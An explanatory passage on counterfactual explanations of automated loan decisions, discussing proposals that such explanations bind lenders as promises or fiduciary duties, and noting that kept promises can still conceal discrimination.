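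### Making the provider keep its word

The last remedy brings the provider's interests closer to the recipient's. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If a loan applicant made the stated changes, the lender would have to approve the loan, even if it had updated its model in the meantime.

This would have helped the applicant who changed jobs. The lender told her to earn £5,000 more and she did, so it would have had to approve her. A lender that didn't want to lend to people in new jobs would have a strong reason to add "and stay with your current employer", the condition the explanation left out. The promise would also protect Sally if the company changed its model while she was studying.

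The lender would bear the risk that circumstances change. In a recession, it might have to honour offers it made in better times, so it would probably protect itself by stating harder routes or adding conditions. An expiry date would limit the risk but make the promise less useful to anyone whose route takes years.

Barocas and colleagues propose a broader duty for providers to act in the recipient's interests when they explain a decision, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Unlike a promise, this duty would cover honest but needlessly expensive advice, such as the MBA. But it would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to establish what was best for each applicant.

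A lender can keep a promise to an applicant and still conceal discrimination. Suppose Bob tells Alice what she needs to do to get a loan, she does it, and he gives her the loan. He has kept his promise, but she still doesn't know that a man with her original application would have got the loan two years earlier.
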